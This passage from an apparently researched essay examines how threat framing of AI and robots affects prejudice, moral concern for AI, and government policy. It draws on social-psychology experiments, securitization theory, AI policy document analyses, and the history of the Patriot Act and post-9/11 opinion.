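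Conflict over resources may have a similar effect. Crimston and colleagues describe work by Susan Opotow in which people were more willing to deny animals moral standing when the animals lived on valuable land. They also list reminders of death as a cause of narrower moral circles, but that claim comes from terror management theory, whose best-known experiment failed to replicate. So threat probably causes some moral exclusion, though survey correlations likely exaggerate the effect.

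In nearly all this research, people exclude the group they think threatens them. In warnings about AI, the threat is a machine, and immigrants and foreigners are at most bystanders. Evidence about Hungarians and Muslims therefore can't show whether fear of AI will make people harsher toward other humans.

### Experiments on robots and other people

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reasoned that the differences between human groups look small next to the difference between a human and a robot. From six studies with 3,312 people, they concluded that thinking about robot workers makes people feel closer to humanity as a whole, and that this reduces prejudice.

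*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. In American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. In further studies, worry about automation was associated with support for stricter immigration policy, and perceptions of both realistic and symbolic threat statistically accounted for the link. Competition for jobs could explain the realistic threat. The symbolic threat, a feeling that immigrants threaten one's values, is harder to connect to a worry about machines, though some people may be quicker to feel threatened by anything unfamiliar.

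Two more recent papers also report harm to relations between people. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, present eight studies in which people who felt threatened by robots were less helpful. They attribute this to collective anxiety, which they found in three of the studies. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, published in 2026 in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, reports three experiments with 1,128 people. It concludes that robots make people feel less in control of their lives, and that people compensate by preferring clear social ranks.

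The table lists the main experiments.

| Experiment | What participants did | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 2 | Read that robots are taking jobs, or that they are a fad | Prejudice against other groups | Slightly lower after the article on lost jobs |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 3 | Rated human groups, with or without a robot to rate as well | Acceptance of the groups as doctors, in-laws and leaders | 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
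| Jackson and colleagues, Study 4 | Shared out bonuses in an imagined community, with or without robots | Gap between White and Black workers | $1.29 with robots, $4.67 without |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 5 | Wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or breakfast | Prejudice against other groups | No overall difference |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 6 | Read that robots may soon take jobs, marry people and run for office, or read a neutral text | Acceptance of other groups | 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale |
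| Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, Study 4 | Considered layoffs, with or without automation | Discrimination against immigrants | Higher with automation |
| Xu and colleagues, Study 5 | Saw a news page presenting robots as more or less threatening | Helpfulness | Lower toward outsiders, unchanged toward their own group |
| Xu and colleagues, Study 7 | Did a writing task about robots | Letters of encouragement to people in need | Less help from people who felt more threat |
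| *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, Study 1 | Read that robots may replace workers, or that they are a fad | Sense of control and preference for hierarchy | Less control, which went with a stronger preference |

The evidence for a solidarity effect is weaker than the number of studies, six, might suggest. In Study 2, the differences were about 0.2 standard deviations, and two of the three measures barely reached statistical significance. If the true effect is that size, an exact replication with the same sample size of 323 would reach significance only about half the time.

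Study 3 has a different problem. Participants may have rated an immigrant surgeon higher only because the next item on the page was a robot surgeon, without thinking any better of immigrants. Study 6 asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots become more common, which nearly gives away the expected answer.

Study 4 is harder to dismiss, because participants judged one person at a time and had no obvious cue to favor anyone. But it still used imaginary money, and the reduction in the gap between White and Asian workers was not statistically significant. Its robots also lived beside humans as near equals, so the study tested the presence of robots more than any threat from them.

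Only Study 5 compared writing about robots with writing about something else unpleasant. People who wrote about robots put one more human group, on average, in the same box as themselves, but they were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that sorting groups into boxes was so absorbing that it weakened the effect.

The evidence on the other side also has weaknesses. The largest study by Xu and colleagues used survey answers from 27,901 Europeans, but it measured generosity with a national score. Everyone in Denmark got 44 and everyone in Bulgaria got 19, so the study had only 28 separate observations of generosity. The scores correlated at 0.81 with national income, and people in poorer countries found robots slightly more threatening. The researchers collected data on income and inequality to adjust for this, but the adjustment can't be very precise with only 28 countries.

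Their experiments are better evidence, and the one with the letters measured actual behavior. But Liying Xu and Feng Yu worked on both the helpfulness paper and the hierarchy paper, as well as *The Influence of Perceived Robot Threat on Workplace Objectification*, which reports harm to relations between colleagues. This overlap makes the three papers less convincing than if they had come from separate teams.

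### The rival explanation and its problems

The most natural explanation for the disagreement is that people react to whoever they see as the rival. If automation leaves ten jobs for twenty people, someone thinking about the jobs will see an immigrant as a competitor, while someone who thinks of the robots as a group of intruders will see the immigrant as a fellow human with the same problem. Jackson and colleagues similarly expect humanoid robots to bring people together and less human-looking automation, such as a self-service checkout, to divide them.

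This fits some of the evidence. Discrimination fell in Study 4, where robots appeared in photographs as members of a community, and rose in the layoff experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, where people had to decide which humans would lose out.

But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiments that used news articles. Xu and colleagues took the news-page method for their fifth study from Jackson and colleagues, and the first experiment on hierarchy also compared an article about lost jobs with one titled "Robots: Just a Fad?" Very similar material reduced prejudice in one laboratory but reduced helpfulness and people's sense of control in another. If the outcome were determined by how a message describes the rival, these experiments should have agreed. Jackson and colleagues also found no significant variation in effect size across their own studies, although some presented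 robots as neighbors and others as a threat to jobs.

The findings may differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. A person can be comfortable living next to an immigrant and still be too anxious to spend an afternoon helping one. Someone can also prefer clear ranks at work and still think that everybody's welfare counts. These differences can't explain everything, because general anxiety should make people less helpful to friends too, and Xu and colleagues found a drop only toward outsiders. A simple test would be to ask the same participants all of these questions after they read the same article.

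Culture may also matter. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort in unequal social structures* (Dolan, 2026) reports that all the participants in the hierarchy experiments were Chinese. Yu told Dolan that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of unequal ranks and that Westerners might react differently. But the link between lost control and hierarchy isn't limited to China or to robots. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Justin Friesen reports experiments in which people who felt less in control preferred hierarchy more strongly in business settings.

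The length of exposure could matter even more, since an article about robots affects a reader for a few minutes, while a closed factory affects a town for decades. Jackson and colleagues also found, in data from 37 countries over 42 years, that prejudice had risen more where automation had advanced fastest. Rising unemployment partly explained this. They suggest that people who don't realize they lost their jobs to robots may blame immigrants. In the same paper's experiments, however, robots reduced prejudice. To predict how AI will affect a society as it spreads, I would give more weight to the historical data, even though countries that automate quickly differ from others in many ways.

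None of this research tested the loss-of-control or rival-state frame. Most of it concerned robots taking jobs, which belongs to the present-harm frame. If the rival explanation is even partly right, a warning about a foreign country's AI should divide people more, and a warning about extinction should divide them less, because extinction threatens everyone and leaves no jobs to compete for. Both predictions are guesses, but they are easy to test.

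In the third hierarchy experiment, 458 participants watched videos of robots either succeeding or failing at tasks such as opening doors. They then read an essay describing society either as well prepared, with strong laws to handle the ethical problems of AI, or as disordered and unprepared. Watching capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy among people who read about a disordered society, but had no significant effect on the others. Believing that laws could handle AI's problems seems to have made people less eager for hierarchy, much as people respond better to a fear appeal when they believe something can be done about the threat.

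### Fear of AI and concern for AI

AI systems themselves might one day belong in the moral circle, and people who fear AI might be the least willing to notice if some future system can suffer. Excluding AI systems does them no harm if none of them can feel anything.

The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, tracks attitudes toward AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on the 1,099 Americans whose views on bans Bullock and colleagues later analyzed. Their answers formed two clusters. One included fear of extinction, a view of AI as harmful, and support for bans on some advanced technology. The other included trust in AI, positive feelings toward it, a belief that language models have some kind of mind, and concern for how people treat AI. People who scored high on the first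 cluster tended to score low on the second.

The researchers worry that publicity about AI risk, though perhaps necessary, could make people care less about AI systems that deserve care. They say experiments are needed to test whether it has this effect.

Support for bans on sentient AI is particularly ambiguous, because a person might want a ban either because AI could harm humans or because humans could harm AI. The main AIMS survey counts support for such bans as a form of moral consideration, while the 2023 supplement groups it with perceptions of risk. People may also want to control AI and still care about it, since the belief that AI should be subservient to humans was not clearly related to either cluster.

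Changes over time give little support so far to the idea that concern for AI falls as fear of it grows. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared Americans' answers in 2021 and 2023 and found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. The perceived threat from AI rose significantly. Support for protecting sentient AI fell, but not significantly, and concern for animal-like companion robots rose.

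Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*, gave the same survey to a representative sample of Americans and to users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The Prolific users saw less threat in AI and also felt less moral concern for it. If fear always displaced concern, the less fearful group should have been more concerned.

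### Describing an AI as autonomous

The experiments that the AIMS researchers called for now partly exist. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues told 2,702 Americans about an invented assistant named Corion. In one version, Corion was autonomous and turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its calculations and decided to read about wind. In another, it stayed off until somebody switched it on. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning it could sense and feel, and the sentient version was described as taking intense pleasure in the breeze.

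Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards they answered questions about AI in general, including how harmful it may be, whether it deserves respectful treatment, and whether the world should ban some advanced developments.

The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the last two varied both. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for the last two experiments are approximate, calculated from the reported test statistics. "None" means no statistically significant effect.

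| What people rated | Autonomy: Exp. 1 | Autonomy: Exp. 3 | Autonomy: Exp. 4 | Sentience: Exp. 2 | Sentience: Exp. 3 | Sentience: Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may be harmful | +0.28 | +0.24 | +0.11 | +0.32 | None | None |
| AI deserves good treatment | +0.44 | +0.22 | +0.24 | None | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Support for bans | None | None | None | +0.30 | −0.15 | None |

Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as both more harmful and more deserving of good treatment in all three experiments that tested this. A machine that chooses its own goals is harder to control, and it also seems more like a person. The finding is a serious problem for the simple trade-off, in which making AI more frightening should make people care about it less.

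The surveys and the experiments can both be right. Suppose Ana likes AI and rates its threat at 2 and her concern for it at 5, while Ben dislikes AI and rates its threat at 5 and his concern at 2. Both then read about an autonomous system and raise each rating by one point. Ben still sees more threat than Ana and feels less concern, so a survey would still find that people who see more threat care less about AI, even though the description increased both ratings for each of them.

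The researchers varied what Corion could do but never told anyone that it was dangerous, so this result doesn't show that a threat frame would increase concern for AI. Autonomy may have increased concern enough to outweigh a small loss caused by fear. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to describe the same autonomous system to everyone and tell only some participants that it had harmed people. The story about overtime may also have made participants sympathetic, and warnings about losing control of AI seldom portray the AI as a victim. Still, those warnings nearly always describe AI as pursuing its own goals, so they may lead people to fear AI, to wonder what we owe it, or both.

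Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI were considerably more likely to support them. The experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. In the first one, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and perceived harm correlated with support for bans at 0.51. Even if perceived harm caused that support, autonomy should have raised support by only about 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.51). The measured increase was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and left it unchanged in the largest. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may have contributed to the reversal, or that labeling autonomy and sentience as separate qualities confused people who normally think of them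 together.

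## Securitization theory and what it finds in AI policy documents

Securitization theory tries to explain how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. A government that fears AI, for example, can act in secret, set aside its usual procedures and call in the army. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

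### How an issue becomes an emergency

Buzan and colleagues kept the traditional idea that security is about survival. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they extended it to five areas (military, political, economic, societal and environmental) and studied how issues become security matters. They described securitization as a three-step process.

1. A speaker declares that something valued, such as a state, a culture or a species, faces a threat to its survival and needs protection at once.
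2. An audience accepts or rejects this claim.
3. If the audience accepts it, measures outside normal politics become possible, such as secrecy or bypassing the legislature.

Suppose a defense minister tells parliament that a hostile state will soon have an AI able to shut down the power grid, and asks for the right to seize private data centers. The theory calls this a securitizing move, whether or not parliament accepts it. If parliament agrees, the government can do something that would have caused an outcry a month earlier. The theory treats the minister's warning as a speech act, a statement that does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparison with placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship.

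This analysis doesn't depend on whether the hostile state really has such an AI. Parliament can accept a false warning or dismiss a true one, so a scholar who says that a government has securitized AI isn't claiming that anyone exaggerated the danger.

Buzan and colleagues still thought it was usually better to move issues out of this category. According to an E-International Relations account of the Copenhagen School, they saw security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. In the long term, they preferred desecuritization, which moves an issue "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process". Emergencies free officials from rules that protect other people, and Wæver had warned in 1993 that states may exploit this to expand their power. In normal bargaining, the people an AI rule would burden can at least object to it.

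This preference assumes that normal politics handles problems reasonably well, which supporters of the mobilizing hypothesis doubt.

### Which audience has to agree

The 1998 book left the second step vague. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of research on the theory, the book requires a warning to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, but doesn't explain how researchers could detect this. One scholar, Jackson, suggested looking for a change in policy. But researchers who infer from a new law that the audience accepted the threat can't then use that acceptance to explain the law.

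A government also has more than one audience. Salter distinguishes the general public, elites, technocrats and scientists, each with different expectations. Roe points out that Tony Blair won Parliament's vote for the 2003 invasion of Iraq without first winning over the British public. The rival-state frame may work similarly in the United States. Slightly fewer than half of Americans think it very important for the government to compete with China on AI, but a president can act by executive order without majority support.

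Thierry Balzacq, who proposed the best-known revision, gives more weight to context. In his account, speakers persuade an audience with metaphors, images, stereotypes and emotions that suit the situation, and the word "security" has no power of its own. "Arms race", for example, probably means more to people who remember the Cold War. Balzacq also drops the requirement that the resulting policy be exceptional, so a policy tailored to the threat is enough to count as securitization. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since governments respond to most problems with some tailored policy.

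### Riskification

Writing about climate change in 2012, Olaf Corry argued that much of what scholars called securitization was something milder, which he named riskification. Riskification treats an issue as a hazard to manage over the long term, without an enemy to defeat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the idea to AI using a framework from Rhinard and colleagues. The table adapts that framework, and the AI examples in its last row are invented.

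| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| Aim of policy | Defend against an outside danger | Govern better and build resilience | Get the most benefit through trade-offs |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Giving up some of one good for another |
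| AI example | Seizing a laboratory's computers | Requiring tests before every release | Accepting some errors in exchange for faster diagnosis |

Riskification also has drawbacks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite work on terrorism by Aradau and van Munster to argue that it can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. An agency can always find more risk to manage, whereas a threat can end when the enemy surrenders.

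### Dangers to all of humanity

Most securitization concerns one country or community. In 2009, Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for cases in which many smaller security concerns become organized around a global danger. People who use the loss-of-control frame are attempting this, because they ask governments to protect humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver thought such attempts face a disadvantage because humanity has no obvious outsiders. People readily identify with a nation because they can compare it with other nations.

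Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote his dissertation on why states often fail to treat threats to humanity as emergencies. He studied attempts to place atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014, according to the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. There is no world government to declare an emergency for everyone, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears argued that if their leaders think mainly about national survival, they come to fear one another more than the shared danger. He expected this to depend on the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups pressing each view, and what leaders believe about the threat.

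This account is plausible, but three cases can't establish which of three factors matters most, and the AI case isn't over. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends the argument by looking more closely at the atomic bomb. A summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, reports that President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and that Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around nuclear weapons and could not easily give them up.

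The same summary describes surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues explained in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a distant worry they could do nothing about. Fear-appeal research similarly finds that a warning affects people less unless it comes with a remedy they believe in.

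*Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's argument to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. Aschenbrenner wrote of protecting the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a national security issue in this way makes it harder for countries to protect humanity together.

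Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic about treating AI as a national security issue. They point out that the United States might make its AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also keep those models from terrorists. They add that states first gave up biological weapons for national reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. But the same motives can make governments race with less caution. In an extreme case, a country could bomb a rival's data centers before the rival finishes a decisive AI system. They think how a government describes the threat and which measures it chooses matter more than whether it says it is protecting the nation or humanity.

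Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk. They ask in their subtitle whether a policy of existential security would safeguard humanity or globalize power. This is a fair question because an authority that could stop every dangerous AI project could also stop many other things.

### When the danger is real

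An obvious objection to the theory's preference for normal politics is that some dangers merit emergency treatment. Few people want a legislature to spend two years debating how to respond to a highly lethal epidemic. The criminologist Ian Loader complains that studies of securitization usually assume an overreaction without showing that one took place, and that they often play down the danger or deny it exists.

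The political theorist Rita Floyd tried to fix this by adapting the ethics of war. Her *Symposium introduction* lists five conditions under which it is morally permissible to begin securitization.

1. A real threat endangers the survival or essential character of something, with a sufficiently high probability.
2. The thing in danger deserves protection. A political order qualifies only if it meets its members' basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders.
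3. The people who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

During the emergency, measures should address only the threat that justified them, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Once the threat has passed, officials have a duty to end the emergency, ideally in public. Securitization is permissible if it meets the five conditions, but *When is securitization morally required* explains that it becomes obligatory only as a last resort.

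The fifth condition is especially useful for AI because even someone who accepts a frightening estimate of the risk still has to compare remedies. Suppose that secret government control of AI laboratories would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%, and that a public licensing system would do the same. Secret control then fails the condition, even though the danger is real and the measure works.

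The first condition is harder to apply, because experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Floyd's test of permissibility depends on the available evidence, so it doesn't require certainty. But honest people who read that evidence differently could apply the same conditions and reach opposite conclusions. The rival-state frame raises a different problem with this condition, because a country can lose a technological race without endangering its survival. Anyone who uses the frame to justify emergency measures therefore has to explain how a rival's lead would threaten the country's existence or essential character.

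Ending an AI emergency would also be difficult. According to the article on nuclear lock-in, even if researchers learned to make advanced AI safe, the problem might not stay solved. The lack of a clear end is a good reason to prefer riskification, which doesn't depend on officials recognizing when the danger is over.

Floyd's conditions are so strict that, as she acknowledges, perhaps no actual securitization has met them. Loader, responding to Floyd, doubts that officials would use them. People in the middle of an emergency have little time for moral theory, and they often deny that they are securitizing anything.

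### What the theory predicts about AI

If securitization theory is right, governments should take exceptional steps on AI mainly after influential people have called it a threat to survival and the relevant audience has agreed. Evidence against the theory would be governments taking the same steps without such warnings, or passing only ordinary laws after audiences had accepted the warnings. Corry's version implies that talk of risk should lead to routine, long-lasting regulation. If governments that talk about risk adopted emergency measures as often as those that talk about threats, the distinction between risk and threat would explain little. Sears's argument implies that great powers will refuse costly joint limits on AI while they fear one another more than they fear AI, so an agreement on such limits during intense rivalry would be evidence against it.

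The theory's supporters can explain away a failed prediction by saying that the audience never accepted the warning. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd makes this harder by separating two kinds of success. In a merely rhetorical securitization, someone declares a threat and the audience consents, usually tacitly. In a full one, people with power also change their behavior, as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Manakos, Carrapico and Farrand (2026) describe a case in between. The European Union succeeded politically in making its supply of computer chips a security matter, but it depended on others for the materials and technology, which prevented rapid results.

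Showing that words caused a policy is even harder, because a real danger can cause both the alarming speech and the exceptional measure. When a river floods a town, the mayor declares an emergency and soldiers arrive with sandbags, but the soldiers might well have come anyway. To separate the effect of the speech from the effect of the danger, researchers would have to compare governments that face similar dangers but describe them differently, and find out what audiences believed before any measure passed. The histories of terrorism and pandemics allow some rough comparisons, but studies of AI policy documents mostly record the language used.

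### Threat and risk in American texts

In an article in the *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once.

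Two government documents show the contrast most clearly. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of all codings and "militarization" 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%. That report also mentioned China 696 times.

The researchers suggest that an institution's job shapes how it talks about AI. They also consider whether the president's party matters, since most of the threat-oriented documents date from Trump's first term, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The simplest explanation for the differences is each document's subject. The highest share of "militarization", 43.7%, came from a Congressional Research Service report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, whose subject makes military language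 likely. The researchers also searched specifically for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their sample can't show how common threat-oriented language is in American policy.

Some of the labels are debatable too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* as threat-based, partly because it mentions extinction and, in their reading, goes beyond ordinary risk management. But the statement proposes no remedy and uses the phrase "mitigating the risk", so another reader could reasonably put it in the other category. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) depends even more on the choice of texts. It compares people worried about extinction, people who want faster development and critical scholars of AI, using one founding text from each group. This illustrates the three positions but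 doesn't show what most of their supporters think.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI as a risk and eventually moving it into ordinary politics. They expect this approach to last longer and make international agreement easier, and they expect threat-based policy to divert resources and sustain a feeling of permanent crisis. These arguments are reasonable, but the word counts don't test them, because the researchers did not compare how long different policies lasted or how well they worked. Biden's order, their main example of risk language, did not last, though probably more because of the change of president than because of its wording.

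### Word networks in Europe, America and China

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) asked why governments that all talk about AI safety regulate it so differently. They collected laws, executive orders and strategy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They then used a computer to record which terms appeared together within a 15-word window as it moved through each text.

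Common words often appear together by chance, so Guo and Zhang used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))] ÷ −ln P(both)

Here P is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair of terms. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has 1,000 windows. "Safety" appears in 100 of them, "health" in 50, and both in 20. The two words would appear together in only 5 windows by chance, so their score is about 0.35. If "system" appears in 500 windows, and with "safety" in 50 of them, the score for that pair is 0, because 50 is the number expected by chance.

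The table shows the main results. The first row shows the share of other terms in the network that each term is linked to, and the last row shows NPMI scores.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms with the most influential connections | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labeling, content |
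| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. On their reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States treats it as a system whose performance engineers can improve, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that technical adjustments alone can't align such regimes.

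The European result has the most evidence behind it. "Health" appears in 975 windows, and 715 of them also contain "safety", though part of this link may come from a stock phrase, since the EU's AI Act often lists health, safety and fundamental rights together. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". Because the windows overlap, each occurrence of a word falls into 15 of them, so "robustness" almost certainly appeared just once in the processed American texts. The same is true of "reliability". The claim that safety means technical performance in the United States may therefore depend on one or two sentences.

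The Chinese result partly reflects the language. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a network built from Chinese texts will join the two ideas whatever the government thinks of them. The American texts also include Biden's order, so a single network for 2023 to 2025 can hide a change of policy between presidents.

The study has a more basic gap as evidence about securitization, because Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI and then examine what happened next. But the most prominent terms in their networks include certificates, employment and content labels, which are common subjects of ordinary regulation. By Corry's definitions, this looks more like riskification, or just politics. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts describe an ideal and may differ from enforcement. Their networks therefore can't show whether European certificates make AI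 safer, or whether the three governments could cooperate, as countries with very different legal systems do on aviation safety.

### Reassurance in government plans

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, found that governments also offer a good deal of reassurance about AI. They read 31 influential strategies, guidelines and military plans from 2015 to 2023, 11 each from China and the United States and nine from the EU. They chose these with the help of a list kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Two researchers each coded half the material for how it described AI's future and its relationship with people.

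All three governments presented AI as a useful tool, its risks as manageable and its military use as important. The EU wrote most openly about dangers such as manipulation and loss of privacy, but treated human oversight and technical standards as the answer. The White House warned in a 2020 document that avoiding AI because of possible harms "could be just as problematic" as the harms themselves. Schmid and colleagues think such language calms the public and also gives governments a stable picture of themselves as providers of security, which scholars call ontological security.

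In these documents, governments often play down the danger from AI itself while stressing competition with other countries, which fits poorly with the idea that they simply exaggerate threats to gain power. Stressing competition is compatible with reassuring people about AI, because a technology too dangerous to use would hardly be worth racing for. Schmid and colleagues add that pursuing military advantage may make the world physically less safe even as it makes governments feel secure.

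Thirty of the 31 documents date from 2022 or earlier, so the study shows little about policy since ChatGPT. The researchers read the Chinese material in English and took many of their examples of China's optimism from a report by a Tsinghua University institute, which may not represent the government's views. They divided the texts between two coders and report no check on whether both would have coded the same passage the same way. They did not ask members of the public whether the documents made them trust AI, or officials whether they believed what they had published.

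## Terrorism and pandemics: what happened when each became a security matter

Governments have treated terrorism and infectious disease as security matters long enough for researchers to study the effects of the policies as well as how officials talked. The four tests for judging an AI policy also apply here: a clear hazard, burdens that fit it, room to check and revise the policy, and durability.

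### The Patriot Act and its expiry dates

President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The Senate had passed it 98 to 1. The law's name, an acronym for "Uniting and Strengthening America by Providing Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism", would have made a vote against it hard to explain to voters.

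Congress passed the Patriot Act in haste, but it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless renewed, which in theory would force a calmer decision later. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two. One of those two, Section 215, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Congress extended it several more times, the last time until 1 June 2015.

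By then the government was using Section 215 in a way few Americans had expected. From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) relied on it to collect nearly all the call records of certain phone companies, which show who called whom and when, but not what they said. A secret court authorized the program and renewed its approval about every 90 days, but it normally heard only the government's side. The public could not object until the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the program in June 2013.

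The privacy board reported on the program in January 2014. Its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that the board's job is to see that the government balances counterterrorism with privacy and civil liberties. Even with classified briefings, the board could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It concluded that the program had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". Techdirt (2014) noted that the board's members disagreed on some points, but a majority also thought the government had misread the law.

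The program might be worth having as a precaution even if it had never been needed, but only if it could do something in an emergency that simpler methods couldn't. A group advising President Obama had concluded a month earlier that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information in time with conventional orders.

The board's first recommendation was to end the program. A year later the government had not done so, according to Common Dreams (2015), and Section 215 was about to expire. Congress missed the deadline but the next day passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection. The expiry clause therefore helped correct the policy, but only after lawmakers and voters had learned from a leak and a critical report how the government was using the law. The public hadn't known this at the earlier renewals.

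### Perceived threat and anxiety after September 11

People who saw a serious threat and people who felt frightened wanted different things from the government. *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) reports a telephone survey of 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. The survey measured perceived threat mainly by asking how concerned people were about further attacks, and anxiety mainly by asking how often they had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

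The two were correlated at 0.57, but many people had one without the other. Although 86% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, most had seldom or never felt frightened.

The table shows how much the estimated probability of holding each opinion differed, in percentage points, between people with low and high levels of threat or anxiety. The estimates adjust for party, education and other characteristics. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

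| Opinion | High perceived threat | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Supports more military action, even with significant American casualties | +21 | −14 |
| Wants the United States to lead in solving international problems | +24 | −14 |
| Approves of President Bush's performance | +10 | −8 |
| Supports special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | +23 | +1* |
| Supports tighter visa restrictions | +19 | −5* |

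Huddy and colleagues explain the split by arguing that people who see a threat want to strike back at its source, while anxious people want to avoid risk, and a war might provoke more attacks. The pattern is similar to that in the experiment from the same months, in which anger, more than fear, made Americans favor tougher policies.

The survey can't prove that anxiety reduced support for war. The question about emotions mentioned the American response as well as the attacks, so people who already opposed the war might have reported feeling anxious about it. The researchers checked this about a year later with a question about terrorists alone, and anxious people were still more likely to oppose war, now with Iraq.

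People who perceived more threat were more likely to support measures against a whole ethnic group. In the full sample, 29% wanted special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans, and 48% wanted Arabs applying to enter the country to be checked more intensively than other people. These measures were poorly targeted, because nearly everyone they would burden had nothing to do with terrorism.

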